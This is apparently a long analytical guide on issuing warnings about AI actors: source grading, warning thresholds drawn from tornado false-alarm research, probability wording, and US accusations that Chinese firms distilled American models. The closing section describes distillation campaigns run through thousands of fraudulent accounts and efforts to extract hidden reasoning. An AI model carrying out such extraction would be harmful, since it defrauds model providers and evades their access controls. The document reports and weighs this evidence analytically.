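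| Beijing had no interest in an AI arms race in 2024 | C3 | Hsu met informed people, but his account reached readers through Gwern, and some contacts may have been discreet |
| China is racing towards AGI | C6 | Helberg held an official post but gave no evidence that anyone could check |

A source's letter grade depends on the question. *Qiushi* deserves an A as a source on what the party wants people to read, but a much lower grade on what the leadership plans in secret. Graders also tend to give claims from reliable sources favorable number grades out of habit. It helps if one person grades the source and another, who does not know where the claim came from, grades the claim.

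### Testing whether sources are independent

Several reports of one leak are a single piece of evidence, and stories about China often reach several outlets from one original source. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a Guangming Online article about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity. Guangming took the story from the *Global Times*, a party newspaper, which took it from the American site Axios. A search would find three outlets in two countries, but only Axios did the reporting. Similarly, Gao's remarks reached the Russian site SIA.RU through the news agency TASS, which took them from the *South China Morning Post*.

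Copying is harder to spot when nobody mentions it. КМГ's *Китайската възможност 2.0* is a commentary by China's state broadcaster that ran in a Bulgarian newspaper under the broadcaster's name. Curierul Național's *„Oportunitatea Chinei 2.0” permite tot mai multor țări să împărtășească roadele* is much the same text in Romanian. Both list advances by Kimi, DeepSeek and Alibaba over eight weeks, call them an example of "innovation at scale", and then give China's score in a ranking of scientific research as 52,735.17. Two writers working separately could both have looked up the score, but they are unlikely to have made the same points in the same order under the same slogan.

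An analyst can test whether two sources are independent by asking how each could have learned the fact, and whether it could have done so without the other's report. Shared mistakes and shared odd wording suggest copying. If only one report contains a detail, such as a name or date, and others later confirm it, that suggests its author did some reporting.

### Weighing a speaker's interests

American companies gain when Washington believes in a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces the claim of a race through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. In an essay opposing safety regulation that might have cost his companies money, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was China winning global dominance. Chinese officials have the opposite interest, because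 export controls are harder to justify if Washington believes China only wants useful tools.

Andreessen could be right about China despite his interest, but he would probably have written the same essay if he were wrong. In November 2026 Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* attacked a *New York Times* opinion article predicting that China would panic over AI and clamp down on its companies. Global Times would have rejected that prediction whatever China's leaders were planning, so its denial is almost no evidence of their plans. Admissions that hurt the speaker, such as the concession in a party magazine that China depends on foreign chips, are better evidence, although writers also use such admissions to ask for funds.

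Critics of the race have interests too. Opponents of AI development, for example, gain if the race turns out to be imaginary, because fear of China is the usual objection to their call for a slowdown.

### Publishing dissent

When members of a group disagree, the group can publish the average view, publish nothing, or publish its judgment with the dissents attached. US intelligence agencies have long attached dissents to their secret estimates. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq included an objection from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The unclassified paper the government released that month left this objection out. The public therefore saw more agreement than there was, and the dissenters turned out to be right.

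A published dissent should identify the step in the reasoning where the dissenters disagree with the majority. On China, most informed people accept the same facts about the 2017 plan, the spending and the *Qiushi* article. They disagree about what a government that wanted AGI would do differently, and sometimes about what counts as racing. Writing only that "experts are divided" hides the source of the disagreement and can lead readers to think one side has secret information.

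The dissenters should write their own paragraph, because a majority tends to summarise the weakest version of an argument it has rejected. The group should also say how many members hold each view. It should not invent a dissent for balance, or give a lone objection the same space as a view that half the members share.

### Rewriting the claim

Helberg's sentence identifies the actor only as a country, doesn't define AGI and contains nothing a reader can check. A group with the evidence available at the end of 2026 could write this instead.

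> Several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, whose chief executive has said so publicly, are trying to build AGI, by which we mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Experts disagree about whether the Communist Party's leadership has made reaching AGI before the United States its first priority for AI, and we think it is unlikely that it has (20 to 45 percent). Our confidence is low because we rely on published plans and press reports and know nothing of the leadership's private discussions. The strongest evidence for a state race is that the party has sought world leadership in AI since 2017, can direct the companies, and would probably hide a crash programme. However, its main targets concern the use of AI throughout the economy, and in 2025 a regulator reportedly told companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip they could have used, which we consider the strongest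 evidence against a race. Two of our nine members accept these facts but put the chance above 50 percent, because they think a government planning for a long race would also protect its own chip industry. We would raise our estimate if the state moved chips from several companies into one project, or paid for a training run as large as the biggest American ones. We would lower it if China gained access to many more advanced chips and the state still let companies use them for commercial services. We will review this judgment in six months.

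## When the evidence justifies a warning

A group can have a good estimate of how likely an actor is to do something harmful and still not know whether to publish it. In the invented state example, one newspaper report about a chip transfer raised the probability of a crash programme to 38 percent. Whether that justifies a warning depends on what people would lose if the group kept quiet and the report was right, and what they would lose if it warned the public and the report was wrong.

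### Deriving the threshold

The decision depends on five quantities:

- p is the likelihood that the actor will carry out the harmful act if nobody warns of it.
- L is the loss the act would cause.
- e is the share of that loss that a warning would avert, from 0 to 1.
- C is the cost of the warning and of the precautions people take because of it, whether or not the warning is right.
- K is the additional cost of a false alarm, which includes the issuer's lost credibility and the harm to the accused.

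A warning averts an expected loss of p × e × L. It costs C for certain, and K with probability 1 − p. It therefore does more good than harm when

p·e·L > C + (1 − p)·K

Solving for p gives the warning threshold:

p = (C + K) / (e·L + K)

Suppose that Larkmoor's untested model would cause $50 million of damage to hospitals, and that publishing a warning and checking the hospitals' systems would cost $2 million.

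| Share of the loss averted (e) | Cost of a false alarm (K) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2/50 = 4% |
| 1 | $10 million | 12/60 = 20% |
| 0.5 | $10 million | 12/35 = about 34% |

If the warning works perfectly and a false alarm does no harm, a 1 in 25 chance of the attack is enough to justify issuing it. If a false alarm costs $10 million, the threshold rises to 1 in 5. It is higher still if only half the hospitals can protect themselves in time.

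Even the highest of these thresholds is well below 50 percent, so a group can be right to issue a warning that will probably turn out to be wrong. If it warned only when the probability was exactly 20 percent, about four out of five of its warnings would be false alarms. Readers who do not know this may think the group is incompetent.

The threshold also determines how strong the evidence has to be. To reach 20 percent, a group that starts at 10 percent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25, and a group that starts at 1 percent needs a ratio of about 25.

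Waiting for better evidence leaves the hospitals less time to prepare. If a month's delay lowered e from 1 to 0.5, the group would need a probability of 34 percent to justify a warning, up from 20 percent. Waiting is worthwhile only if the group expects to learn something that could change its decision.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives strange results for catastrophes. If L is $50 billion and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to about 0.02 percent, so almost any rumour would justify a warning. Nobody can tell from evidence about intentions whether a probability is 1 in 4,000 or 1 in 40,000. Several developers and states would pass the threshold at once, and a warning that named them all would not help people decide which to watch.

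K would change too, because a state falsely accused of planning a catastrophe might act rashly, and so might its rivals. If K were a tenth of L, the threshold would be about 9 percent. However, the formula treats a sure loss of $50 million as equal to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $50 billion, and people may reasonably pay more to avoid a loss from which they could not recover. For possible catastrophes, a group could require at least one fact that an independent source has confirmed before it accuses anyone in public, and pursue weaker leads privately.

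Most of the inputs are guesses, so a group can use ranges. If e is between 0.5 and 1 and K is between $5 million and $20 million, the threshold is between 13 and 49 percent. The group should then publish at 60 percent and keep quiet at 5 percent, wherever the true values fall in those ranges. At 30 percent the answer depends on e and K, so its members should argue about those. They should also agree on the ranges before they estimate p, because someone who wants to publish can always find a value of K that permits it.

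Warnings often burden people other than those who issue them. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004. The National Weather Service issued the warnings but did not have to pay for that time, which was worth $2.7 billion a year.

An accuser has even less reason to count the full cost, since much of it falls on the accused. Suppose that $8 million of the $10 million in the Larkmoor example is harm to Larkmoor and $2 million is the group's lost credibility. A group that counts only its own loss will use a threshold of about 8 percent instead of 20 percent. A rival developer might welcome the harm to Larkmoor. Someone with no stake in the dispute should therefore estimate K. Giving the accused a chance to reply before publication reduces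 K, because the reply may expose a mistake.

Misses also damage credibility. Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service. If a miss cost the group $10 million in credibility, the threshold would fall from 20 to 17 percent. The formula also treats the actor's plans as fixed, although a warning can change them.

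### Moving the threshold or improving the evidence

As the first section showed using signal detection theory, lowering the threshold for a warning reduces misses but increases false alarms. The table below applies the costs from the Larkmoor example to the same 200 military build-ups, 100 of which end in an attack. Each miss costs 50, each correct warning costs 2, and each false alarm costs 2 plus K.

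| Where the threshold lies | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if K = 10 | Total cost if K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 50 | 1,568 | 6,068 |
| Halfway | 31 | 31 | 2,060 | 4,850 |
| High | 50 | 16 | 2,792 | 4,232 |
| Halfway, with better evidence | 16 | 16 | 1,160 | 2,600 |

Of the first three options, the low threshold results in the least harm when false alarms do little damage, and the high threshold results in the least when they do a lot. Better evidence reduces both false alarms and missed threats, and it results in the least harm in both columns.

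*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) provides an example with realistic forecasts. In a computer task, students managed road maintenance for 60 winter nights, 18 of which turned out to be freezing. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt them on a freezing night cost $5,000. This is the simplest case of the formula, with e = 1 and K = 0, so the best threshold is 1,000/5,000, or 20 percent. The table shows, for each of four thresholds, what would happen to someone who started with $70,000 and always followed the advice of a program using that threshold.

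| Program advises salting when the chance of freezing is at least | Nights salted | False alarms | Missed freezes | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $14,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $15,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $10,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $0 |

The 20 percent threshold leaves the most money, although 29 of its 45 recommendations are false alarms. Raising the threshold to 40 percent removes most of the false alarms but uses up the whole budget.

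American tornado forecasters have made a similar trade-off. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) note in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that since 2012 the forecasters have raised fewer false alarms but also detected a smaller share of tornadoes. An expert quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* said that the forecasters' skill had not changed, but that they were using "a higher threshold for warning". The economist Kevin Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, because tornadoes were more likely to kill people in areas where an above-average share of warnings were false alarms.

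### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

How large K should be depends partly on whether Simmons is right. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the question in laboratory experiments, described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), in which he threatened volunteers with an electric shock and then cancelled it. When he threatened them again, they showed weaker physical signs of fear, such as smaller changes in heart rate. But the volunteers could do nothing to protect themselves, so the experiments show that a cancelled threat makes people less afraid of the next one, not that it makes them ignore advice.

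Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for differences such as storm strength and how far ahead the warning came. They found that where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. They also estimated that false alarms and shorter notice did about equal harm, so the Weather Service could not save lives just by moving its threshold for issuing warnings in either direction. Their evidence is indirect, because they knew how many people died but not whether those people had ignored a warning.

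LeClerc's road-salting task measured decisions directly. He and his supervisor, Susan Joslyn, analysed the choices of 354 students, most of whom received advice from the program at one of the four thresholds. Some of them also saw the probability of freezing. The students followed the advice most closely at the 20 and 30 percent thresholds. They followed it less closely at 10 percent, where false alarms were most common, and at 40 percent, where the advice was poor.

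LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, concluded that slightly lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly affect compliance or decision quality, but that showing the probability improved both. Showing the probability saved participants about $50 a night in expected costs, while the gap between the worst and best thresholds was only about $44. In Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), they called false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" to people's failure to heed warnings. The participants were psychology students playing for small prizes, and the false alarm rates in the four groups ranged only from 53 to 68 percent, so a larger difference might have had a larger effect.

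Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks. People were less likely to have taken protective action in counties where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. The odds of acting were about 18 percent lower for every ten-percentage-point increase in that share.

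The people Trainor's team interviewed did not seem to know how common false alarms were. About 65 percent rated the frequency in their area 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false alarms. Their ratings also did not predict whether they acted. So it is unclear how false alarms could have discouraged them, and some other difference between the counties might explain the result. Only 11 percent of the households the researchers tried to reach took part.

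The interviewers also asked what a false alarm was. About 41 percent of respondents described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen. Another 35 percent described a warning issued without good reason, and a few of them spoke of being lied to.

The largest of these studies found no cry-wolf effect. In 2016 Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States online. The share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they said they had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. After a false alarm, 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, and 38 percent said they would second-guess them. The researchers advised forecasters to issue a warning when they were undecided.

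That advice goes somewhat beyond the survey evidence. People do not always do what they say they will, and some respondents were recalling storms from long before. On average, 87 percent of the warnings in the respondents' counties were false alarms, so the survey included few people who were used to accurate warnings. People who worry about tornadoes may both take shelter more often and notice more false alarms.

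False alarms are only one possible reason people ignore warnings. In the driving experiments reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored the warning sounds whether the sounds were fairly reliable or unreliable. Qin (2024), in *Sources of Bias in Naturalistic Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people often fail to protect themselves from severe weather even when doing so would be worth the cost.

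Together, the studies suggest that false alarms do some damage to later warnings, but probably less than forecasters feared. K should be above zero, even for a warning that accuses nobody. An issuer who keeps raising the threshold to protect its reputation will miss real dangers and may gain little credibility. Stating the probability seems a better way to keep people's trust.

### From tornadoes to accusations

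A false claim that a company plans to skip its safety tests can drive away that company's customers and staff, and it can draw suspicion away from a developer that really does plan to skip its tests. A false tornado warning accuses no one, and for this reason alone K should usually be higher for accusations than for storms.

Forecasters learn within the hour whether a tornado has touched down, and they issue enough warnings to calculate an error rate, but a watchdog group may issue three warnings in a year and never find out what the accused intended. Its audience has to judge each warning by whether the evidence seemed good at the time. Trainor's interviews suggest that many people judge even tornado warnings this way, since a large share of those interviewed distinguished a reasonable mistake from a baseless alarm. A group that publishes its evidence can show that its mistake was reasonable.

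Unlike a storm, an actor can call off its plan when it hears the warning. Bakshi and Pinker (2018), in *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*, point out that the public may then mistake the absence of an attack for a false alarm and respond less to the next warning, even though the first was right. After a holiday weekend passed without the attack that US officials had feared, David Maxwell argued in War on the Rocks that the warnings might have helped to prevent one. He may have been right, but an issuer could make the same argument after any false alarm. It needs separate evidence to support it, such as preparations that the actor began before the warning and abandoned afterwards.

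*Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) analyses a mathematical model in which an adversary can delay its attack. The delay makes people tire of warnings, but it also gives the expert who issues them less reason to exaggerate, because each exaggeration will look like a false alarm. In the model, the expert and the people relying on the warnings can both be better off overall. This has not been shown to happen in practice.

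Israel's experience in 1973 suggests how much one apparent false alarm can matter. In the spring, Israeli commanders saw signs that Egypt was preparing for war and called up some of their reserves. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely. Egypt did not attack, so people trusted Zeira's judgment more. In early October the signs returned, Zeira again thought war unlikely, and Israel delayed a full mobilisation until the morning of the Egyptian and Syrian attack. People still disagree about whether Egypt had meant to attack in the spring, so the first warning may not have been a false alarm.

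An adversary can create false alarms on purpose, by moving troops or planting rumours until its opponents stop reacting. Gartenstein-Ross and Panehal's *Terrorist Feint*, an article about alerts in New York and Baltimore, warned that repeated false alerts would wear down Americans' vigilance. Anyone warning about an adversary's intentions therefore has to consider whether the adversary wants the warning issued, a problem weather services don't have.

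The weather studies therefore support only the modest conclusion that a few honest mistakes need not ruin the credibility of someone who issues accusations. They do not cover harm to the accused, the downsides of a warning that succeeds, or deliberate deception, and these may matter more.

### Between silence and alarm

A group that doubts its evidence can still warn people without publishing an accusation. It can privately tell partners, such as a regulator or the people who would be harmed. It can also publish a conditional statement about what will follow if the actor takes a particular step, without claiming that the actor intends to take it. In Larkmoor's case, this could read: "If Larkmoor starts training before it names an outside tester, it will break its promise, and hospitals should update their software at once."

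Grabo objects to the phrase "if he so decides" because it reassures readers. That objection does not apply to a conditional statement if readers can observe the condition and the statement gives them something to do.

Each step has its own costs and benefits, and so its own threshold. In the example below, the loss is still $50 million, and the other values, in millions of dollars, are invented.

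| Step | e | C | K | Better than silence above | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell partners privately | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 14% | From 14% to 26% |
| Publish a conditional statement | 0.35 | 1 | 3 | 20% | From 26% to 55% |
| Publish a full warning | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 34% | Above 55% |

At a likelihood of 40 percent, the expected gain over silence is $2.9 million for telling partners, $4.2 million for the conditional statement and $2 million for the full warning. The group should therefore publish the conditional statement. If silence were the only alternative, a likelihood of 34 percent would be enough to justify a full warning. Because the two milder steps are available, the group should wait until the likelihood reaches about 55 percent before issuing one.

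If these costs also applied to the invented state, the data-centre boom (14 percent) would barely justify a private message, the single newspaper report (38 percent) would justify a conditional statement, and a confirmed chip transfer (69 percent) would justify a full warning.

Researchers who study other hazards have had similar ideas. Pinker (2007), in *An Analysis of Short-Term Responses to Threats of Terrorism*, modelled how a government could combine private warnings to its security forces, public warnings and extra guards. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a 2026 paper, suggests presenting volcano alerts as signs of raised risk, like fire-danger ratings, instead of as predictions of an eruption. When no fire follows, people judge a fire-danger rating less harshly than they would a failed prediction.

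Private warnings can be unfair to those who don't receive them. In December 1988 an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Helsinki that someone would bomb a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States. The embassy in Moscow posted a notice about the threat for its staff, but the government did not tell the public. On 21 December a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Investigators concluded that the call had been a hoax and the timing a coincidence, but many people were still outraged that officials had known about the threat when ordinary passengers had not. The State Department later adopted a "no double standard" policy, under which it shares with the public any credible threat information it gives its staff.

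A group can apply a similar rule by asking who could protect themselves if warned. If only Larkmoor's regulator can act, a private message may be enough. If every hospital needs to update its software, warning only those in a favoured association would leave the others exposed. When a group warns people privately, it should also set a date for going public if they have done nothing, because they may choose to ignore the warning.

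Governments sometimes warn the public and privately inform another state at the same time. On 7 March 2024 the US embassy in Moscow publicly warned that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings, including concerts, and told Americans to avoid crowds for 48 hours. According to the White House, US officials also passed information to the Russian authorities. The 48 hours went by without such an attack, and on 19 March President Vladimir Putin dismissed the Western warnings as blackmail. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow, so it would have been a mistake to count the warning as a false alarm when the 48 hours ended.

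These steps work only if everyone knows what each one means. In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) found surprisingly little agreement among US intelligence agencies about how to define warning and describe its different kinds. A watchdog group should therefore write down, before it has a case, what it will tell partners, what it will publish, and how likely the act must be before it does either. Otherwise its members will argue about the rules and the evidence at the same time, and those who most want to publish will tend to favour the lowest threshold.

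## Wording a warning: what is known, how likely it is and how good the evidence is

A group that issues a warning has to choose words that readers will understand as it does. In 1951 US intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the people who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

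### The American and British scales

Intelligence agencies now tie a fixed set of words for likelihood to percentages. American analysts use the scale in ODNI's analytic standards (Intelligence Community Directive 203). British analysts use the Probability Yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for their work.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
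|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% or more |

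The American probability bands share endpoints, so an analyst can call a 20 percent chance either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, so no term covers a 22 percent or 52 percent chance. British analysts have to round such figures up or down, but they spend less time arguing over differences of a point or two that the evidence could never settle.

The scales differ most in the middle. An American analyst would call a 42 percent chance of an attack "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it "a realistic possibility". A reader comparing their reports would think the British analyst was more worried. The psychologists Karl Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed in 1999 that such differences in tone affect decisions. People were much more willing to recommend a treatment with "some possibility" of helping than one whose benefit was "quite uncertain", although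 they took the two phrases to mean similar probabilities.

Other bodies use the same words differently. In the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" means a probability above 66 percent. A group that writes "likely" therefore has to tell readers what probability it means.

### Likely, with low confidence

The coin toss and the rumour in the first section had the same likelihood but deserved different confidence. In practice, low confidence means that the next piece of evidence could change the estimate a lot. Suppose a watchdog group is estimating how likely Larkmoor is to skip its safety tests, and could arrive at 70 percent in two ways.

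Suppose a group estimates a 70 percent chance that the developer Larkmoor, which has cancelled a testing contract, will skip its tests. The group may have studied 200 developers that cancelled such a contract, 140 of which went on to skip the tests. One more developer would then move the estimate by less than half a percentage point. Or the group may have only a contractor's word. It thinks there is a 75 percent chance that he knows Larkmoor's plans, and it puts the chance of skipped tests at 90 percent if he does and 10 percent if he doesn't. The estimate is again 70 percent (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), but one phone call to find out whether he attends the planning meetings would move it to 90 or 10 percent.

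The group could write "likely" in both versions, but with high confidence in the first and low confidence in the second. A regulator might act at once on the first version, but should make the phone call before acting on the second.

In January 2025 the CIA said with low confidence that the Covid-19 pandemic was more likely to have come from research than to have started naturally. Many headlines reported that the agency now favoured a laboratory leak, and the articles mentioned the low confidence only in the body. Someone who read only the headline would not know how easily the agency might change its mind.

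### How people read probability words

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested how well the public understands the IPCC's terms for probability. In their 2014 study, more than 10,000 volunteers, in 25 groups across 24 countries, read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probabilities the panel meant. Their estimates were closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". When the researchers put the number range next to the word, the estimates moved closer to the official meaning in every language tested.

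Readers are much more likely to interpret a probability term as intended when its numerical range appears beside it. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements that used the American intelligence terms. Some readers saw the range in brackets after the term, some could open the full table in another window, some could see the range by pointing at the term, and some saw only the terms. On average, 66 percent of the answers from people who saw the brackets agreed with the official meaning, against 32 percent from people who saw only the terms. The table and the pop-up ranges did not substantially help. A group that explains its terms in an appendix should therefore expect most readers to guess what they mean.

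David Mandel and Daniel Irwin, who study intelligence analysis for the Canadian government, asked in 2021 whether the words help at all. In an experiment with 1,202 people, numbers alone worked as well as words and numbers together, and both worked better than words alone. So a group could write only "we put the chance at 55 to 80 percent". The main reason to keep the word is that reporters will supply one if the group does not, and may choose a worse one.

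Confidence terms are harder to fix. In a later paper, Irwin and Mandel asked 41 intelligence analysts and several hundred other people to interpret both kinds of wording. Lower confidence mostly moved people's estimates, including analysts', when logically it should have widened the range around the same estimate. ODNI's rule of putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences may not be enough to prevent this. An issuer could help by replacing the confidence label with the reason for it, as in "we have only one source, and he may be wrong".

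Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) found that national security professionals who read numerical estimates were less willing to support risky action, and more eager to collect more information, than those who read estimates in words. Critics of numbers worry about the opposite, that officials will treat them as exact and act rashly. However, the study also found that using numbers made the professionals more overconfident when they had to make the estimates themselves, especially those who were less accurate. Producing numbers therefore seems riskier than reading them, which is another reason for a group to average several members' estimates.

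### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Issuers may also fear that readers will stop trusting them if they admit doubt. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some readers saw a plain figure on a subject such as unemployment or immigration, and others saw the same figure with its uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little. Vague wording, such as a remark that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, caused most of the fall, while a numerical range hardly reduced trust.

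In 2021 Claudia Schneider and colleagues reported two experiments in which 2,140 Americans read about whether eye protection reduces the spread of Covid-19. People who were told that the evidence was of low quality trusted the information less, and thought eye protection less effective, than people who were told nothing about its quality. Those who were told that the evidence was good reacted much like those who were told nothing. Readers thus seem to assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise. An issuer that doesn't disclose that its evidence is weak therefore gains trust but misleads its readers.

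John Kerr and colleagues (2022) compared persuasive articles with balanced ones that gave risks, benefits and uncertainties. British readers trusted the balanced article on Covid-19 vaccines as much as the persuasive one, and the balanced article on nuclear power more. Readers who began neutral or opposed were most likely to prefer the balanced version. But the persuasive article on nuclear power, though less trusted, produced more support for nuclear power. Leaving out caveats may therefore help a campaigner who wants a law passed this month, but a group that expects to issue more warnings has more to gain from including them.

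These experiments concerned statistics and health advice, not accusations that an opponent would attack. An accused company can quote the admission "our confidence is low" as proof that the charge is baseless, an effect that none of the studies measured.

### The distillation accusations

American accusations that Chinese companies copied American AI models combined strong and weak evidence in the same documents. The alleged method, distillation, is training one AI model on the outputs of another. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, three Chinese developers sent more than 16 million questions and requests to its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. It noted that distillation is a legitimate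 method that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models.

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memorandum to federal agencies that "foreign entities, principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models (quoted in CNAS, 2026). The memorandum named no company (Defense One, 2026). A State Department cable then named the three companies that Anthropic had accused, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

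On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on distillation campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). The agencies listed the American models each company had used and dated the campaigns to late 2024 or earlier. They added that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives a detailed account.

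A reader could take five different claims from these documents.

| Claim | How the US government worded it | How far the public evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| People in China trained models on the outputs of American ones | As fact | Very strong, including Chinese researchers' own papers |
| The named companies did it in bulk through disguised accounts | As fact | Strong for three companies, thinner for the others |
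| It was central to the companies' strategy | As fact in one sentence, as an inference in another | Disputed, and probably different for each company |
| The Chinese government knew | "Likely" | A reasonable inference without direct evidence |
| The Chinese government directed it | Not claimed | No direct evidence, and some signs against it |

The claims about the government depend on the claim about the companies, so they cannot be more probable than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90 percent chance that the companies did it, and a 70 percent chance that the government knew if they did. The chance that both are true is 63 percent. If there is a 20 percent chance that a government that knew also gave the order, the chance of state direction is about 13 percent. With these numbers, a reader who took "likely aware" to mean "probably ordered" would greatly overestimate the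 chance of state direction.

### What the evidence supports

Chinese sources provide the best evidence that distillation happened. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to help train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material. The researchers had no reason to invent this. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* cites a Chinese test in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. That is weaker evidence, because a model can also pick up such phrases from chatbot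 answers posted online.

The claim that particular companies used disguised accounts in bulk depends mostly on the American companies' records. Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence" from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders cannot check the logs behind these claims. "High confidence" describes the evidence and does not state how likely the claim is to be true, though most readers will take it to mean near certainty.

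A disguised location proves little by itself. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so anyone there who wants to use it has to go through an intermediary, and the intermediaries mix their customers' requests. Anthropic also described hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill. That is stronger evidence, because ordinary customers would rarely produce such a pattern.

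The advisory is partly independent of Anthropic's disclosure. They share some details, such as MiniMax's change of target within 24 hours, which probably came from the same logs and should count only once. But the agencies also covered three more companies and models released after February. OpenAI has also made accusations. Defense One reports that it told a House committee in February that it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts" by DeepSeek. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI later linked part of an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI's wording is careful, because an attempt may fail and a person associated with a company may act without its approval.

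The agencies worded the claim about strategy in two ways. Lyngaas's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* quotes them as writing that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns "indicate" that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' model development. Readers can see from that wording that the claim is an inference and what it is based on. Elsewhere the agencies stated as fact that the campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy", according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

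The scale of the distillation supports this claim more strongly for some companies than for others. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, estimated in Interconnects that MiniMax and Moonshot had together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, enough to improve a model meaningfully. His own team had used 20 billion tokens for a similar stage of training. But he thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect and were probably the work of a small team. He did not consider distillation a "crucial factor" for the Chinese companies. His estimate covers only the use of Claude that Anthropic detected, and DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI.

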